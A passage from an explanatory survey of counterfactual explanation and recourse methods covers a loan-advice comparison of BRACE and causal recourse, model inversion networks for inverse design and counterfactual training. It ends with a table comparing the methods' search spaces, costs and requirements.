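| Causal recourse | $4,308 | 32.8 | 24 | $131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | $3,736 | 33.3 | 24 | $112 |
| Distance between background causes only | $2,727 | 35.7 | 27.2 | $76 |

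The monthly payments are the loan divided by the number of months, without interest. Fatemi and colleagues argue that BRACE's advice is the most practical because it raises the monthly payment less than the two methods that only shorten the loan. The last row is even better by that measure, but she would have to wait three years for a much smaller loan. BRACE keeps the payment lower by reducing her loan by $572, which doesn't help if she needs the full amount.

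The comparison with causal recourse is also not exact, because Karimi and colleagues treated the length of the loan as something people can't set directly. Their set-up would have ruled out the answer in the table. BRACE saves computation by not testing every possible combination of actions, but it still needs all the causal equations. Fatemi and colleagues tested it with a simple logistic regression rather than a neural network.

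### Designing an input from nothing

A chemist who doesn't care about any particular powder may just want the strongest one. This is inverse design, and its formula has no distance term:

maximise f(x) over all possible inputs x

Here f is the real score, such as measured strength, and we have only a set of past measurements. Training a predictor on those measurements and then searching for the input with the highest prediction generally works poorly, as Kumar and Levine (2019) explain in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*. A predictor is reliable only near its training data, and the search quickly finds an input whose score the predictor greatly overestimates.

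A backward explanation runs the same risk, but its distance penalty limits how far the search can go. Inverse design needs another restraint. Kumar and Levine train a second network that works the other way round: it takes a score y and a list of random numbers z and produces an input with that score. The random numbers are necessary because many different powders can have the same strength. The search then covers only y and z, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

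- the ordinary predictor, given the new input, must return a score close to y
- z must be a likely draw from the distribution used in training

The first condition relies on the tendency of two separately trained networks to give different predictions for an input unlike anything in the data. This lets the search go somewhat beyond the best score on record while still limiting where it can go. But both networks learned from the same measurements, so they can make the same mistake. If every strong powder in the data had the same irrelevant texture, both would associate that texture with strength.

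Unlike a backward explanation, the result also wouldn't show why the powder on the bench was weak. It might be an excellent recipe that has nothing in common with that powder.

### Changing the model instead of the search

All these methods take the predictor as they find it. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, instead train the predictor so that an ordinary search gives better answers. In each round of training, their procedure:

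1. picks some training examples and a random new class for each, and runs a gradient search for counterfactuals
2. compares each finished counterfactual with a real example of the new class, and adjusts the model to favour the real one
3. takes counterfactuals from early in the search, when they have barely changed, and trains the model to keep giving them their original class

The last step makes the model less vulnerable to tiny changes in its input. For an immutable attribute such as age, the procedure copies the counterfactual's value into the real example before comparing the two. A mismatch in age then adds no penalty, and the model has to compensate through attributes that people can change.

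Across nine data sets, counterfactuals came on average 16% closer to real examples of the target class. With the immutable attributes held fixed, the distance to a successful counterfactual fell by 18% on average, but results varied widely. The distance fell by 66% on one set of credit records but rose by 18% on another and by 35% on handwritten digits. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that small, meaningless changes had easily fooled the ordinary digit classifier, so the longer distance on digits may be a good sign.

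For the credit records with the 66% drop, a separate measure of how strongly the model responds to age, the protected attribute, rose from 0.16 to 0.71. The method should have lowered it. Recourse that requires smaller changes therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped relying on age.

Because retraining produces a different model, a lender can use this method when building a new model, but an auditor can't use it to find out why last year's model rejected someone. Even if a counterfactual resembles real approved applicants, following it can change the prediction without improving the outcome being predicted.

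### The methods side by side

Most methods in this family return one answer or a ranked list. The method in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues, 2022) returns a range of edits instead. It searches the attribute list of a GAN and keeps the edits that offer the best compromises between looking real, changing little and shifting the model's output a lot. Someone can then look at the pictures before choosing λ.

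In the table, "condition" means that an answer has to meet the target, and "penalty" means that missing it adds to the loss.

| Method | What the search changes | Distance or cost | How it enforces the target | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual (2017) | Attributes in a record | L1, scaled by typical variation | Penalty with a rising weight | The model's gradients |
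| Livermore backward explanation | Named attributes fed to an image generator | L1 on attributes | Penalty | The model's gradients |
| Attribute-Informed Perturbation | Named attributes and latent code | On both lists | Penalty; stops at the target class | The model's gradients |
| LeapFactual | Latent code | None; moves in small leaps | Repeats until the class changes | The model's predictions |
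| Russell's integer program | Attributes in a record | Weighted L1 | Condition | The weights of a linear model |
| Flipsets | Allowed changes from a menu | Shift in percentiles | Condition | The weights of a linear model |
| REVISE | Latent code | Between the original and decoded records | Penalty; stops at approval | The model's gradients |
| Causal recourse | Actions and their effects | Cost of the actions | Condition | A model the solver can handle, and the causal equations |
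| LEWIS | Actions | Cost of the actions | Minimum probability of approval | Past inputs and decisions, and a causal diagram |
| Improvement-focused recourse | Actions on causes of the outcome | Cost of the actions | Minimum probability of a good outcome | A causal diagram or equations that include the outcome |
| BRACE | Background causes | L1 on attributes plus L2 on causes | Condition, or a penalty with a rising weight | The model's gradients, if it uses a penalty, and the causal equations |
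| GAN search with three goals | Attributes fed to an image generator | Size of the change, as one goal | None fixed; a larger shift in output counts as better | The model's outputs |
| Model inversion networks | A score and random numbers | None | Highest score on which two networks agree | Past inputs and their measured scores |
| Counterfactual training | The model's own weights | L1 in the searches during training | Penalty in those searches | Everything, since it retrains the model |
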